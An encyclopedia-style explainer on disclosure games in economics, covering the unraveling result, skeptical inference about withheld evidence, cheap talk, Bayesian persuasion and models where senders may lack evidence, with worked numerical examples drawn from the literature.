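# Unraveling of disclosure: when skepticism about withheld evidence forces it out, and when it does not

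## What is a disclosure game?

A disclosure game is a model in which one party holds evidence that a second party would like to see. The first party decides whether to show it, and the second then acts on either the evidence or the fact that none was shown. Disclosure games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists built the first ones around 1980 to study sellers and buyers, and have since applied them to company accounts, regulation and trials. The best-known result is *unraveling*, in which, under certain conditions, one holder after another chooses to disclose, until only the holder of the worst evidence has no reason to.

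A restaurant has a B for hygiene from the local health department, in a town where posting the grade is voluntary. In the version of this example on VoxEU, a policy website for economists, the owner has three options. The owner can post the B, so diners know that the kitchen is good but not great. The owner can claim an A, which is very risky because the lie is easy to catch and violates truth-in-advertising laws. Or the owner can post nothing and let diners draw their own conclusions.

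The owner is the *sender*, who has private information and chooses what to show. The diner is the *receiver*, who draws a conclusion from what the sender shows and acts on it, here by eating at the restaurant or walking on. The grade is the sender's *type*, the private information that matters to the receiver. The health department's certificate is *verifiable evidence*, a message that the sender can withhold but cannot forge, so only senders for whom it is true can send it. A line on the menu about the spotless kitchen is *cheap talk*, a statement that any sender can make, true or not, and that nobody can check. *Silence* means showing no evidence, so a restaurant with a glowing menu and an empty window is silent.

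How much should a diner read into an empty window? *Bayes' rule* gives the answer once the diner knows what each type does: the new probability of a type is its share among all the cases in which the diner would see the same thing. Suppose that of ten restaurants four have an A, four a B and two a C. All the A restaurants post their grade, half of the B restaurants do, and neither of the C restaurants does. That leaves four empty windows, two of them at B restaurants and two at C restaurants, so

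P(C | silence) = P(silence | C) × P(C) / P(silence) = (1 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5.

Seeing an empty window raises the probability of a C from 20% to 50%. A diner who still puts the probability at 20% is a *naive receiver*, who learns nothing from silence. A diner who assumes every restaurant with an empty window has a C is making the *skeptical inference*, treating silence as a sign of the least favorable type that could have stayed silent. In this example, the skeptical diner would be wrong for half of the restaurants with empty windows.

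Bayes' rule takes the owners' behavior as given. To predict that behavior, economists look for an *equilibrium*, which consists of a pair of strategies and the receiver's beliefs. Each side does its best given the other's strategy, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If every restaurant posted its grade, an empty window would have probability zero, and Bayes' rule could not determine what a diner should believe on seeing one because it would require dividing by zero. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed the trouble this can cause with an equilibrium of a looser kind. A buyer resolves to ignore everything a salesman reports, and the salesman, who has nothing to gain by reporting, says nothing useful. Each does the best possible against the other, but only because the buyer would ignore even precise and relevant evidence. Milgrom ruled out such cases with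 a stricter concept, the sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson, which requires the buyer to form a conjecture after any report the salesman might make and buy the best amount given that conjecture.

### Three models of communication

Cheap talk is the model with the fewest restrictions on the sender. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can learn when the sender may say anything without penalty. In their equilibria, the sender divides the range of possible types into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true type. In a standard example, the type is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to choose an action equal to the type, and the sender wants the action to be 0.05 higher. Exact reports aren't credible, because a sender whose numbers the receiver believed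 would add 0.05 to each of them. The most informative equilibrium instead has three messages, for types below 2/15, types between 2/15 and 7/15, and types above 7/15. A type at either boundary is indifferent between the two neighboring messages, so no type gains by switching. The number of intervals falls as the gap between the two sides' preferred actions grows, and in this example a gap of 0.25 or more means the receiver learns nothing. Likewise, the restaurant owner wants more customers whatever the grade, so the menu conveys no information about it.

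In a model of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom called this a persuasion game and represented a report as a set of possibilities that must contain the truth. The set may be a single point, which is full disclosure, the whole range, which is silence, or anything in between. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the same device and illustrated it with a diamond that weighs one ounce. Its seller may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two ounces. The sender learns the truth before deciding how much of it to disclose.

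In Bayesian persuasion, the sender makes that decision earlier. It chooses what to investigate, and commits to reporting the outcome, before knowing what the outcome will be. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both start from a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge would always acquit without an investigation and would convict 30% of the time after a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, even knowing how the investigation was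 designed. The scheme works only because the law obliges the prosecutor to report the full result. If the prosecutor could withhold an unfavorable result after seeing it, this would be a disclosure game.

Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a single formula covers this range of games by assigning a cost to each message given what the sender knows. In cheap talk every message costs the same. In a disclosure game a message costs nothing if it contains the truth and is infinitely costly if it does not. In the prosecutor's case every message except the exact result is infinitely costly. Real senders often fall between the first two cases. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) let the cost of a lie grow with its size and scaled that cost by a number k, which is zero in cheap talk and very large when lying is close to impossible. For values in between, almost every sender exaggerates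 and the receiver discounts the exaggeration. When Kartik also allowed vague statements and free silence, and set the two sides' interests far apart, the model produced unraveling where lies were prohibitively costly and no information where they were free. The prediction that silence will collapse therefore depends heavily on how hard the evidence is to fake. *Communication games between managers and market*, Jiang's lecture slides on company reporting, treats costly misreporting as a third class of model alongside cheap talk and verifiable disclosure.

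### The papers of 1978 to 1981

The result grew out of a problem that George Akerlof posed in 1970 in a paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. If buyers cannot tell good items from bad ones, all items sell at one price, which reflects average quality. Owners of better-than-average items find that price too low and leave the market, which lowers the average further. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, asked whether these owners could have their items' quality certified instead of leaving. Using examples from the labor market, where the uncertain quality is that of workers or jobs, Viscusi found that certification "unravels from the top down", much as good cars leave Akerlof's market.

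Grossman and Hart (1980) came to the subject from securities law. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* analyzes tender offers under a rule that requires the bidder to state its purpose in buying. A tender offer is an open offer to a company's shareholders to buy their shares, often to take control.

A year later Grossman, writing alone, generalized their result and asked what a law requiring particular disclosures would add to a ban on lying. Supporters of disclosure laws argue that sellers mislead buyers by withholding facts that would cost almost nothing to reveal. Under competition the answer seemed fairly obvious, since a good seller who would otherwise be lumped with bad ones can disclose and charge more. Grossman therefore concentrated on a monopolist whose product is new to buyers. The model also excludes any continuing relationship between the seller and the buyers, which removes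 reputation as a motive for candor and makes the conditions most favorable to withholding. Grossman concluded that even this seller would disclose in full if buyers reason correctly.

The warranties in Grossman's title are for products whose quality a seller cannot easily describe or prove. For example, a car's build quality is hard to document, but breakdowns are easy to observe, so a warranty against breakdown can take the place of evidence. Grossman showed that if buyers dislike risk, and the chance of breakdown depends only on quality, buyers will take anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them.

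Milgrom's starting point was more abstract. Economists had no general way to model "good news", and so could not prove even that good news about a company raises its share price. Milgrom defined one observation as more favorable than another if, whatever the receiver believed beforehand, it leads to a better distribution of beliefs about quality, better in the sense that anyone who prefers higher quality would rather face it. This turns out to be equivalent to a condition on likelihoods. Write f(x | θ) for the probability of observing x when the true quality is θ. Then x is more favorable than y exactly when, for every pair of qualities with θ higher than θ′,

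f(x | θ) / f(x | θ′) > f(y | θ) / f(y | θ′).

For x to be better news than y, it has to support the higher quality more than y does. A month without a breakdown is good news about a machine because a more reliable machine is more likely to have such a month. This definition ranks pieces of evidence, and "assume the worst" has no clear meaning without a ranking. Milgrom applied the definition in four settings. One was the persuasion game, which he used to ask when a buyer can rely on a salesman and when the buyer should pay for independent information. He noted that the argument for full disclosure was essentially the one in an earlier working paper by Grossman, with a slightly different concept of equilibrium.

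### What the unraveling result assumes

The result needs five premises.

1. The sender cannot forge evidence. Milgrom had in mind product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. Grossman added that where checking a claim afterwards is free, honest sellers would guarantee their claims, so buyers can treat a claim without a guarantee as silence.

2. The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence. Diners know that the health department has graded the restaurant. Milgrom acknowledged that the model takes this to an extreme, since in effect the buyer can verify even the salesman's statement that there is nothing more to report. Milgrom suggested making the number of facts in the salesman's possession random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue it.

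3. Showing the evidence is free, and so are checking and understanding it. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who has done important research on ulcers. To explain it properly the doctor would have to give the patient something like four years of medical school. A boast about being the world's best ulcer doctor is quick, but nobody can verify what "best" means.

4. The receiver knows which way the sender's interest runs. A restaurant owner always wants diners to think better of the kitchen, so there is no doubt about which grade the owner would least like to reveal.

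5. The receiver draws the inference. It is not enough for diners to notice the empty window. They have to ask why the owner left it empty, work out which grades would make an owner do so, and choose a restaurant accordingly.

Much of the later theory consists of dropping one of these premises and working out which results still hold. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) sorted that literature by the premise each paper dropped, and added an easily overlooked premise, that the receiver has no information of its own about the sender. If diners have heard even vague reports about a restaurant, and the only available evidence is a coarse grade that is easy to earn, there can be an equilibrium in which good restaurants do not post the grade. The weakest restaurants that earned it have the most to gain from posting it, so diners may take posting as a sign of weakness. Harbaugh and To were trying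 to explain why, in the opening example, many restaurants with an A do not put it in the window.

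## Why does assuming the worst force full disclosure?

When all five premises hold, unraveling follows from simple arithmetic. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory game small enough to work through by hand. A computer picks a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it only to the sender. This number is the sender's type. The sender must either report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the number, choosing any whole or half number from 1 to 5. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the true number, while the sender earns more the higher the guess, whatever the true number is.

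The receiver guesses the reported number if there is one, and otherwise has to work out which types of sender stay silent. For each group below, the best guess is the group's average.

Suppose all five types stay silent. Their average is 3, so the receiver guesses 3. Type 5 could raise the guess from 3 to 5 by reporting, and type 4 could raise it from 3 to 4, so both report. Type 3 has nothing to gain yet, since the guess is 3 either way. But once types 4 and 5 report, silence can only come from types 1, 2 and 3, and the guess falls to 2. Type 3 now does better by reporting. That leaves types 1 and 2, whose average is 1.5, so type 2 reports as well. Only type 1 is left, so a receiver who sees silence guesses 1. Type 1 gets a guess of 1 with or without a report, so it may do either in equilibrium.

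Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, describe these rounds as a hypothetical process of reasoning. Players who are rational, and who know that everyone else is, foresee where it ends and disclose at once. In a market, the rounds can also take place over time. Benndorf and colleagues quote George Akerlof on car insurers that offered cheaper cover to drivers who installed a GPS tracker. Akerlof expected careful drivers to install one first. Insurers would then see the remaining drivers as worse risks and charge them more, until some drivers without a tracker might be unable to get insurance.

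### The general proof

Unlike the arithmetic above, a proof by contradiction does not have to start from universal silence or assume five equally likely types. Suppose two or more different types stay silent in an equilibrium where the receiver always believes verifiable evidence. The receiver cannot tell the silent types apart, so it makes the same guess for all of them. By Bayes' rule, this guess is their average, weighted by how common each type is and how often it stays silent. An average of different numbers is below the highest of them, so the highest silent type would get a higher guess by disclosing. This is a contradiction, because no type can gain by switching in equilibrium. Therefore, at most one type stays silent.

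If only one type stays silent, it has to be the lowest. If only type 3 stayed silent, the receiver would guess 3 on seeing silence, and types 1 and 2 would do better by staying silent too. The only other possibility is that every type discloses. Bayes' rule then doesn't determine the guess after silence, but equilibrium does, because type 1 would stay silent if the guess were above 1. So the receiver's guess after silence is 1 in either case.

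The process ends at the same point regardless of how common each type is, but the proportions affect how much each type gains by disclosing. If type 2 is nine times as common as type 1, the average of the two is 1.9, so type 2 gains only 0.1 by disclosing. Even a small cost of disclosure would cancel that gain.

The proof assumes that the sender wants the receiver to guess high and that each type can prove what it is. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) examines games in which proving one's type brings no gain. In one of them, a buyer can prove to a monopolist how much a product is worth to the buyer. Suppose that half of the buyers value the product at 2 and half at 3, and that supplying it costs the seller nothing. If all buyers stay silent, a price of 2 earns the seller 2 per buyer, while a price of 3 loses half of the buyers and earns only 1.5, so the seller charges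 2. Buyers want to appear to value the product less, so those with a value of 2 should be the ones who want to prove it. But doing so would get them the price of 2 that they already pay, and buyers with a value of 3 would only raise their own price by proving theirs. Everyone can therefore stay silent in equilibrium, even though every buyer holds perfect evidence and the seller reasons correctly.

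In an example from Wu (2022), *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, job applicants cannot prove their exact type. A firm is hiring for its finance or its accounting department. Applicants may be financial analysts, accountants or unskilled, and there are as many analysts as accountants. A degree proves that an applicant has one of the two skills but not which one. All applicants prefer finance to accounting, and either job to none. The firm can identify unskilled applicants because they have no degree to show, but it cannot fully separate analysts from accountants. In the best equilibrium, analysts always ask for finance and accountants do so half the time, so two-thirds of the degree holders who ask for finance are analysts. An analyst in finance earns the firm 1 and an accountant there costs it 2, so the firm expects to break even on these applicants, and it hires half of them. Accountants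 are willing to mix their requests because they value a finance job at twice an accounting job, which makes a half chance of finance worth the same to them as a certain job in accounting.

The receiver must also be able to respond in small enough steps. Suppose the receiver in the five-type game could guess only whole numbers. If types 1 and 2 both stayed silent, guesses of 1 and 2 would be equally good, since each would be right half the time and off by one otherwise. A receiver who guessed 2 would give type 2 no reason to disclose, so both types could stay silent in equilibrium. If the receiver could also guess in half-units, the best guess would be 1.5, and type 2 would gain by disclosing. Jin and colleagues let receivers guess in small enough steps that full unraveling was the only prediction.

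### Vague but true statements

So far the sender could only give exact evidence or stay silent, but in Milgrom's persuasion game it may also be vague. Type 3 may say "at least 3", hoping that the receiver will average over 3, 4 and 5 and guess 4. But the same reasoning applies within this smaller group. Type 5 would do better to say "5" than to accept a guess of 4. Without type 5 the average is 3.5, so type 4 would do better to say "4". Only type 3 has no better statement to make, so the receiver should take "at least 3" to mean exactly 3. In Milgrom's own example, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may conclude that it does not exceed the standard by much.

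The receiver's general rule is to guess the lowest type for which the statement would be true, which economists often call a skeptical posture. Type 3 then cannot get a guess above 3, because any true statement it makes must include 3 as a possibility. It can get exactly 3 by saying "3", "3 or 4", "3 or 5" or "at least 3". The receiver learns the type in all four cases, even though three of the statements are vague. Silence is the vaguest statement of all, so it leads to a guess of 1. Type 1 gets a guess of 1 whatever it says, because every true statement it can make includes 1.

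Milgrom used a property of averages to prove that vague statements cannot conceal anything in equilibrium. In the five-type game, the receiver's guess after any statement is the average of the types that make it, so the guesses across all types must average 3, just as the types do. If one type got a guess above its own number, another would have to get a guess below its own, and that type would do better by proving its exact number. Every guess is therefore exactly right, whatever statements the senders choose. Wu later proved more generally that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender can prove anything true and always prefers a higher action, and if the receiver's marginal utility diminishes.

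Milgrom's model has one seller and one buyer. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) extends the question to several parties who each have private information and are about to play a game with one another. Before the game starts, each may reveal some or all of that information in statements the others can rely on. The paper gives sufficient conditions for everyone to reveal everything, and uses examples from commonly studied games to show when revelation will and will not occur.

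Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, also studied disclosure before a game, and asked when an equilibrium with full disclosure exists. In the equilibria they examined, they describe the other players as skeptical because those players attribute any departure from full disclosure to a single, worst-case type.

Even when such an equilibrium exists, there may be others in which people withhold information. According to Ali and colleagues, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if the receiver can respond to concealment with an inference bad enough to make it unprofitable. But every equilibrium is fully revealing only if each possible group of silent types includes one that would strictly gain by separating. In the example of buyers with values of 2 and 3, if the seller assumes that a silent buyer has a value of 3 and charges 3, no buyer gains by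 staying silent, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. Universal silence at a price of 2 is also an equilibrium. A skeptical seller would get the information and a seller who starts from the average buyer would not, but the rules of the game don't determine which kind of seller the buyers will face.

### Skepticism as a belief and as a policy

In the five-type game, assuming the worst can be a belief that any silent type is type 1, or a policy of guessing 1 after silence no matter who is actually silent. The belief is accurate in equilibrium, because no type other than 1 stays silent.

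Milgrom's paper describes skepticism as both a belief and a policy. The abstract describes buyers who expect withheld information to be unfavorable, while the introduction has the decision-maker adopt "a strategy of *extreme* skepticism". Within the model, the belief and the policy lead to the same guess, but they differ once senders depart from the equilibrium.

Suppose that types 2 and 3 stay silent along with type 1, perhaps because they have not thought the game through. The accurate guess is now 2. If the receiver's loss is the square of the error, the average loss is 2/3 with a guess of 2 and 5/3 with a guess of 1. Assuming the worst also hurts type 3, which the receiver treats as type 1. But it gives both types 2 and 3 a reason to disclose next time, whereas a guess of 2 gives type 2 no reason to do so.

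The policy brings this benefit only if senders know about it before they choose and believe that the receiver will stick to it after seeing silence, when a guess of 2 would be more profitable. Economists say a receiver has *commitment* if it can bind itself in advance to a rule for responding to evidence and silence. Milgrom's model uses sequential equilibrium, which rules out commitment by the buyer, so the buyer's skepticism in that model can only be a belief.

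An accurate belief can also be milder than the worst case. Milgrom considered a seller with more facts than the buyer has time to absorb. Suppose the seller has ten test results and the buyer can take in only three. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the best three and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. Assuming that all seven were disastrous would be a mistake, because the seller had no chance to show them. If the seller shows only two, the buyer assumes the worst about the other eight. The buyer's skepticism should therefore depend on how much the seller could have shown.

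### How many rounds does the argument need?

If senders know about the receiver's policy of assuming the worst and believe the receiver will follow it, they need only one step of reasoning. A type 2 sender sees that the receiver will guess 2 if it discloses and 1 if it withholds, so it discloses. Without such a policy, senders and receivers may need many steps of reasoning about each other's thinking to reach the same conclusion.

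Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, counted the steps for a seller who may make vague but true statements about quality. They did not assume that the players were already in equilibrium. They assumed instead that each player is cautious, in the sense of never entirely ruling out any behavior that the reasoning so far leaves open. With two possible qualities, 2 and 3, the argument has three levels:

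1. A buyer who receives an exact statement believes it, since the seller cannot lie.
2. A seller with quality 3 says so, because anything vaguer carries some risk that the buyer will buy less.
3. A buyer who hears "2 or 3" infers that the quality is 2, because a seller with quality 3 would have said so.

A cautious seller at the second level discloses if the buyer might assume the worst, even if the seller does not know that the buyer will.

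With four qualities, the seller needs up to six levels of reasoning and the buyer up to seven. The buyer needs one level to interpret an exact statement, and two more for every further quality that the statement leaves open. Complete silence is therefore the hardest message to interpret correctly. If the pattern continues, the buyer would need nine levels with five qualities. The five-type game took only three rounds of disclosure, partly because Li and Schipper count the seller's and the buyer's steps separately. The five-type calculation also began with a receiver who guessed the average, which led types 4 and 5 to disclose together. Earlier experiments with other games had rarely found people reasoning beyond four levels, and Li and Schipper had leaned toward expecting unraveling to fail.

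The number of rounds also depends on how far apart the types are and on any cost of disclosure. Benndorf and colleagues used a game with six workers whose productivities are 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. Each worker may pay a fee to reveal this number and earn a wage equal to it. Workers who conceal it each earn the average productivity of the concealing group. A computer pays the wages, so the receiver makes no errors, and each worker's difficulty is predicting what the others will do. With a fee of 100, exactly one more worker gains by revealing in each round.

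| Round | Workers still concealing | Wage if concealing | Best worker's pay if revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six | 483 | 507 |
| 2 | 582 and below | 458.2 | 482 |
| 3 | 551 and below | 427.25 | 451 |
| 4 | 510 and below | 386 | 410 |
| 5 | 448 and 200 | 324 | 348 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The top worker only has to compare the 507 from revealing with the 483 from concealing. The worker with 448 has to expect all four of the better workers to reveal, which requires each of them to have reasoned far enough. One failure near the top can stop the process. If the worker with 607 conceals, the worker with 582 would earn 482 by revealing and 483 by concealing, and so conceals too.

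Lowering the fee to 28 makes the game much easier by cutting the number of rounds from five to two. Three workers now gain by revealing in the first round, even if everybody else conceals, and the next two gain in the second. With either fee, all but the least productive worker reveal in equilibrium.

A continuous range of types shows how quickly the hidden group shrinks. Let the type be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, let disclosure be free, and let the receiver guess the average of the silent types. If everyone is silent the guess is 1/2, so all types above 1/2 disclose. The remaining types average 1/4, so those above 1/4 disclose as well. The type above which senders disclose and below which they stay silent is the *disclosure threshold*. Writing t(k) for the threshold after k rounds, with t(0) = 1,

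t(k) = t(k − 1) / 2 = (1/2)^k.

Each round halves the silent group. Three rounds leave the lowest 12.5% of types hidden, five leave about 3%, and seven leave less than 1%, though no finite number of rounds reveals every type. Even moderately thoughtful players would therefore disclose most of the evidence, leaving only the least favorable hidden.

This calculation assumes that the receiver also reasons through each round. A naive receiver guesses 1/2 after every silence, so no sender with a type below 1/2 will disclose, however many rounds the sender can think through. The half of types that stay hidden have a true average of 1/4, so the receiver overestimates them by 1/4 on average. Milgrom and John Roberts raised this concern in 1986, in a paper that also considered whether competition between senders could make up for unsophisticated receivers. As Benndorf and colleagues recount, Milgrom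 and Roberts suggested that buyers may fail to see that no news is bad news, and that more sophisticated firms may then reveal only favorable information.

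## What if the sender may have no evidence?

Unraveling can stop partway, even when everyone reasons perfectly, if some senders have no evidence. Suppose that in the five-type game the computer shows the sender the number only half of the time. A sender who has not seen the number has to stay silent and cannot prove having no evidence. In ten typical games, five senders have no evidence and each of the five types holds evidence once. If types 1 and 2 hide theirs, the receiver faces seven silent senders: five without evidence, whose numbers average 3, plus a 1 and a 2. The best guess is (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7, or about 2.57. That is higher than types 1 and 2 would get by disclosing and lower than the other types would, so nobody gains by switching. Further reasoning cannot push the guess down, because the five senders without evidence stay silent however the receiver interprets silence.

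Milgrom had suggested a model in which the sender may have no evidence, but did not pursue it. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is withholding information or has none. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. The model's central quantity is the *evidence probability*, p, which is the receiver's probability that the sender has evidence. In the standard version, p is the same for every type, and a sender with evidence either shows all of it or stays silent.

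### How the threshold depends on p

Let the type be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that senders with evidence disclose only if their type is above a threshold t. Silence then has two sources. With probability 1 − p the sender has no evidence, and the average type is 1/2. With probability pt the sender is hiding evidence, and the average type is t/2. The receiver's best guess after silence is the weighted average of the two. A sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between showing t and accepting that guess, so

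t = [(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t].

Multiplying out gives p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. Writing s for the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

t = s / (1 + s).

The sender stays silent with probability s, and a share 1 − s of silent senders are hiding evidence.

| Evidence probability p | Threshold t, also the guess after silence | Probability of silence | Share of silent senders who are hiding evidence |
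|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

Hiding disappears slowly as p rises. When p is close to 1, the threshold is roughly the square root of 1 − p, so the receiver's doubt has to shrink a hundredfold for the threshold to shrink tenfold. At p = 0.99, only one sender in a hundred lacks evidence, but nine in a hundred have evidence and withhold it. So when something raises p, such as a log of what a person or an AI system has read, more senders can still hide evidence than the small remaining doubt suggests.

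Senders who hide evidence gain at the expense of those who have none. At p = 0.75 the two groups are the same size. The average type is 1/2 among senders without evidence and 1/6 among those hiding it, but the receiver guesses 1/3 for both.

The equation does not depend on the uniform distribution. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, state the version that Jung and Kwon derived for any continuous distribution. With m for the average type and F(x) for the probability that the type is below x, it is

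(1 − p)(m − t) = p ∫ F(x) dx, integrating over all x up to t.

As t rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so only one threshold solves the equation. The right side is positive, so t must be below m. So a sender with better-than-average evidence always discloses, however low p is.

In Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, the probability of disclosure depends only on p if the type follows a normal distribution. The mean and the spread don't matter. A wider spread puts more types below any given threshold, but it also makes silence look worse, which lowers the threshold by exactly enough to cancel the effect. So if investors already know which firms are profitable, the model does not support the claim in some empirical work that more profitable firms are more likely to disclose.

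### Should the receiver still assume the worst?

In this model, a receiver who follows Bayes' rule guesses t after silence, and t is above the worst type, 0, whenever p is below 1. Guessing 0 would be a mistake even at p = 0.99, because one in ten silent senders has no evidence, and the average type among those senders is 1/2.

The mistake increases the receiver's average error even if it brings out all the evidence. Suppose that at p = 0.75 the receiver announces in advance that it will guess 0 after silence, and senders believe it. Every sender with evidence above 0 discloses. But the quarter of senders without evidence have nothing to disclose, and guessing 0 for them produces large errors. The average squared error over all games is 1/12, compared with 1/27 when the receiver guesses 1/3 and some senders hide their evidence. No other announced guess does better than 1/3. Lowering the guess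 draws out more evidence but is less fair to senders without any, and finding the guess that minimizes the average squared error leads to the same quadratic equation as before. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a line of papers, beginning with Glazer and Rubinstein in 2004, that identified conditions under which a receiver likewise gains nothing from commitment when the sender's evidence is given from the start.

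The receiver is still skeptical of silence, but less so. It assumes that any sender who could gain by hiding evidence is hiding it, but not that a silent sender is the lowest type. Still with p = 0.75, the average silent type would be 0.35 if senders hid everything below either 0.2 or 0.5. The average is lowest, at 1/3, when they hide everything below 1/3. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski likewise describe the equilibrium valuation as the lowest one consistent with what investors know.

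According to Jung and Kwon, outsiders can discover that a manager had been withholding evidence when bad news arrives from another source and the manager responds by showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. Suppose that after a silence at p = 0.75, investors unexpectedly learn from another source that the type is below 1/3. Their guess after continued silence falls to 1/9, so managers with evidence of a type between 1/9 and 1/3 now gain by showing it.

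Senders in the "no evidence" group may not know their type, but Smith notes that they may also know it and be unable to prove it, or not care what the receiver thinks. Clinical trials fit the model well because they produce verifiable results that greatly affect a company's value, at times investors cannot predict. Earnings guidance fits less well because it is hard to imagine a firm with no useful information about its own earnings. Managers also volunteer bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, possibly because they want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits. When managers clearly have the information, Smith thinks the cost of disclosing it is a more likely reason for silence.

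### Several pieces of evidence

A sender with many pieces of evidence can show the good ones and withhold the rest instead of staying silent, a strategy the literature calls *sanitization*. Hyun Song Shin analyzed it in papers from 1994 and 2003. It works when the receiver does not know how many pieces exist.

Suppose a company may have run up to two trials of a drug, and completed each with probability 1/2, regardless of the drug's quality. A completed trial succeeds with probability 0.8 if the drug is effective and 0.4 if it is not. A hospital starts from a 50% probability that the drug is effective, and the company shows it one success. The missing trial is either one that never finished or a failure. An effective drug leaves such a gap with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and an ineffective one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The odds that the drug is effective are therefore

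(0.8 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.8) = 1.5 to 1,

or 60%. A hospital that ignored the gap would say 67%, and one that treated it as a certain failure would say 40%.

How the hospital should interpret a missing result depends on how likely the company was to have finished the trial. If the company completes each trial with probability 0.9, the same single success leaves the hospital 47% confident, slightly less than before it heard anything. The company still shows the success, because showing nothing would leave the hospital at 16%. When the receiver knows exactly how many results the sender could have shown, as in Milgrom's example of a seller with ten test results, it should treat every missing result as unfavorable.

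In this example the company can decide about each trial separately, but a sender can't always do this. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) gives the example of a prosecutor who may have a witness who saw the defendant commit the crime at 8 in the morning. There may also be a second witness who saw the defendant commit it at 11, and the contradiction would get the case thrown out. A prosecutor with only the first witness has a good case, but a prosecutor with both could present only the first. In the equilibrium Rappoport describes, the prosecutor with one good witness does no better than a prosecutor with none.

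Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. The investors do not know when trading began, so the manager can cut off the early part of the record, but cannot remove bad weeks from the middle. In equilibrium, some managers leave in early losses that they could have cut. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that managers with only slightly poor records would do better to show theirs. Managers with bad records therefore differ in how much they show. Some include early losses, and investors would be no more impressed if they left them out.

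Most work on senders with an unknown number of signals studies a single encounter, as *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes. One might expect a long series of encounters to defeat selective presentation, but Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, found that it may not. In their model an agent is either good or bad, and in every period it sees two test results and must show exactly one of them. The receiver knows all this, so there is no doubt that the sender has evidence. What matters is how accurate the tests are:

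- If each result is right 80% of the time, a good agent gets two good results in 64% of periods, and has to show a good one at least that often. A bad agent gets at least one good result in only 36% of periods. The two ranges do not overlap, so a long enough record reveals the type whatever the agent does.
- If each result is right 60% of the time, a good agent has to show a good result in at least 36% of periods and a bad agent can do so in up to 64%. Both can show good results half of the time, and then even an infinite record is uninformative.

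Bird and Frug show that an agent can exploit this in equilibrium. The agent shows good results whenever it can until the receiver is confident enough to accept it. From then on, both kinds of agent report good results equally often, so the receiver learns nothing more.

### Which receivers are more skeptical?

In Dye's model, the receiver's guess after silence is lower when p, the probability that the sender has evidence, is higher. Rappoport extended this to evidence of any form and found that a more skeptical receiver is one who expects the sender to have more evidence, under a formal definition of "more evidence".

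Say that type a can mimic type b if a could show everything that b could show, simply by leaving things out. Let f and g be the beliefs of two receivers about the sender's type before any disclosure. The first receiver expects more evidence than the second if, for every such pair,

f(a) / f(b) ≥ g(a) / g(b).

One receiver expects more evidence than another if, whenever one type of sender could pass for a second type by omitting evidence, the first receiver thinks the type with more evidence is relatively more likely than the other receiver does. Rappoport proved that every type of sender then gets a less favorable response from the first receiver, whatever preferences the two receivers share. Conversely, if both receivers consider the same types possible and the first responds less favorably under all shared preferences, then the first must expect more evidence. These games usually have several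 equilibria, and the theorem concerns the one that is best for the receiver.

The definition doesn't specify whether the extra evidence is good or bad. It also requires more than a higher expected number of items. Suppose one receiver thinks a sender is equally likely to have zero, one or two items, and another puts 30% on zero, 10% on one and 60% on two. The second expects 1.3 items rather than 1, but thinks the sender is much less likely to have one item than none. If a sender who could be hiding a single item stays silent, the second receiver may therefore respond more favorably than the first, depending on the receivers' preferences.

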